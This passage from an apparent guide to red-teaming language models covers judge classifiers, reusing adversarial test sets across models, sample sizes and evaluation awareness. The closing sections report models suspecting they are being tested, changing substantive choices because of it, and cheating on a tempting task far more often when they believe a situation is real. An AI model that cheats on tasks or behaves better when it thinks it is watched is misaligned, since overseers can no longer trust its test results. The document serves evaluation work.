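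The classifiers did much worse on the prompts than on the pictures, passing about 69% of the prompts that people considered unsafe. A pipeline that judges only the prompts to save money would therefore miss many unsafe cases, at least when testers deliberately write innocent-looking prompts.

People need an easy way to label outputs themselves so that they can check a judge's decisions. The DEF CON contest had no labelling tool, so entrants had to describe their judgments in their reports. McGregor and colleagues say that adding one would be the most powerful single improvement they could make, and that the confusion caused by the automatic scorers they offered instead outweighed the benefit. Lee and Kahng gave their judge model the user's own labels as examples and let the user overrule it. This should make the judge follow the user's policy more closely, though it will also copy the user's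 mistakes.

Whoever reviews the judge's decisions should read some of the replies it passed as well as those it flagged.

### Running the set on the next model

A set of tests written against one model may not suit another. Kaushik and colleagues studied whether questions written to fool one model are useful more generally. They recruited 984 crowdworkers, 741 of whom wrote questions about short Wikipedia passages. The researchers randomly assigned these writers to fool a model called BERT, to fool another called ELECTRA, or to write ordinary questions with no model involved. All the writers worked from the same pool of passages for the same base pay, and those working against a model earned a bonus for each question that fooled it.

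The researchers then trained several models on equal numbers of questions from each group. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial questions. RoBERTa gained 6 to 9 percentage points on three such sets when trained on questions that had fooled BERT. But on twelve other question sets, training on adversarial questions usually gave worse results than training on ordinary ones. BERT did significantly better with ordinary questions on nine of the twelve, and more than ten points better on six. Adding the adversarial questions to the original training data, instead of using them alone, reduced the disadvantage.

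That is good evidence about training, because the writers were randomly assigned. But to be useful as a test, a question only has to expose a weakness that the next model might share, and the study's figures are more favourable on this point. RoBERTa had learned from the same original questions as BERT, and no writer had tried to fool it. It gave exactly the right answer to 33% of the ordinary questions but only 7% of those that had fooled BERT. Some of the difference may come from faulty questions, since the researchers checked only a fraction of them. Even so, RoBERTa seems to have shared most of BERT's weaknesses.

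The two models had similar designs. Wallace's trivia questions did not always carry over between programs with different designs. Tests should therefore be most useful on the next version of the same model, and a developer who switches to a very different system will probably need new ones.

Kaushik and colleagues also found that trying to fool a model changed what people asked. In samples of 100 questions, 18 of those written to fool BERT required numerical reasoning, compared with 7 of the ordinary ones. The BERT questions were also less often about people and dates, perhaps because writers noticed that BERT handled those well. A developer who wants to know how often a model fails in everyday use therefore can't rely on its failure rate on testers' finds, and needs a separate set of questions that resembles what users actually ask.

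Unsuccessful attempts are worth keeping too. Models trained on a random selection of the adversarial writers' questions usually did better than those trained only on the successful ones. Failed prompts are also useful for testing, because a prompt that didn't fool this version of a model may fool the next.

Comparing two versions of a model requires enough runs. If the old model fails the Nevada test in 6 of 20 runs and the new one fails in 2 of 20, the difference is 20 percentage points with a margin of error of 24 points, so the model may not have improved at all. With 100 runs each and the same failure rates, the margin falls to 11 points. Even a perfect score can mislead, because a model that fails 14% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of passing 20 runs in a row.

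A developer can also improve the score without fixing the weakness, by adjusting the model until it passes these particular tests. Hiding some variants from the people who make the fixes guards against this. Hiding a whole type of variant, such as every invented court ruling, works better, because a model that has learned only to doubt invented bills will fail on the rulings.

### When the model suspects a test

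Testers can no longer safely assume that a model will take an implausible scenario at face value. Until recently, models mostly did, so a tester could still learn something from such a scenario. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

A model that suspects it is being tested may not act differently, so how often suspicion affects its choices is a better guide than how often it arises. Anthropic has tried to measure this by examining the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that suspicion shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate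 of how the behaviour changed, or even in which direction.

A small experiment gives some idea of how large the change can be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation that tempted it to cheat on a task. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and the temptation to cheat was obvious.

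If suspicion can have this much effect, good test results become hard to interpret. A hypothetical model might misbehave 34% of the time when it believes a situation is real and 7% when it believes it is being tested. If it recognizes the test 96% of the time, the developer will measure a failure rate of about 8%, less than a quarter of its rate with real users. Bad results are easier to interpret. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise treating misbehaviour as important evidence even if the model thought the situation was simulated.

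Testers therefore need to write scenarios that could happen. The original Nevada prompt would be a poor test today. An "AI Sanitation Bill" sounds like a joke, and the prompt called it a House bill, although the lower chamber of Nevada's legislature is the Assembly. A current model might detect either clue. If it answered that the bill doesn't seem to exist, the developer couldn't tell whether the model checks unfamiliar laws in general or had only reacted to an odd prompt. A dull title, the right chamber and a user with an ordinary reason for asking would make a much better test.

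Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make its simulated conversations more realistic, along with 70 scenarios. But the built-in scenarios are public, so future models may learn to recognise them from their training data. Scenarios that a company builds from its own testers' finds and keeps private should stay useful for longer.

A developer can check whether a model behaves differently when it is told it is being tested by running each scenario twice, with and without a line saying that it is a test, as peralice did. A large gap between the results means that it does, so its good results deserve less trust. A small gap is harder to interpret, because the model may behave the same way regardless, or it may have treated both versions as tests. Reading its written reasoning can help to separate these explanations, but only if the reasoning mentions the possibility of a test.
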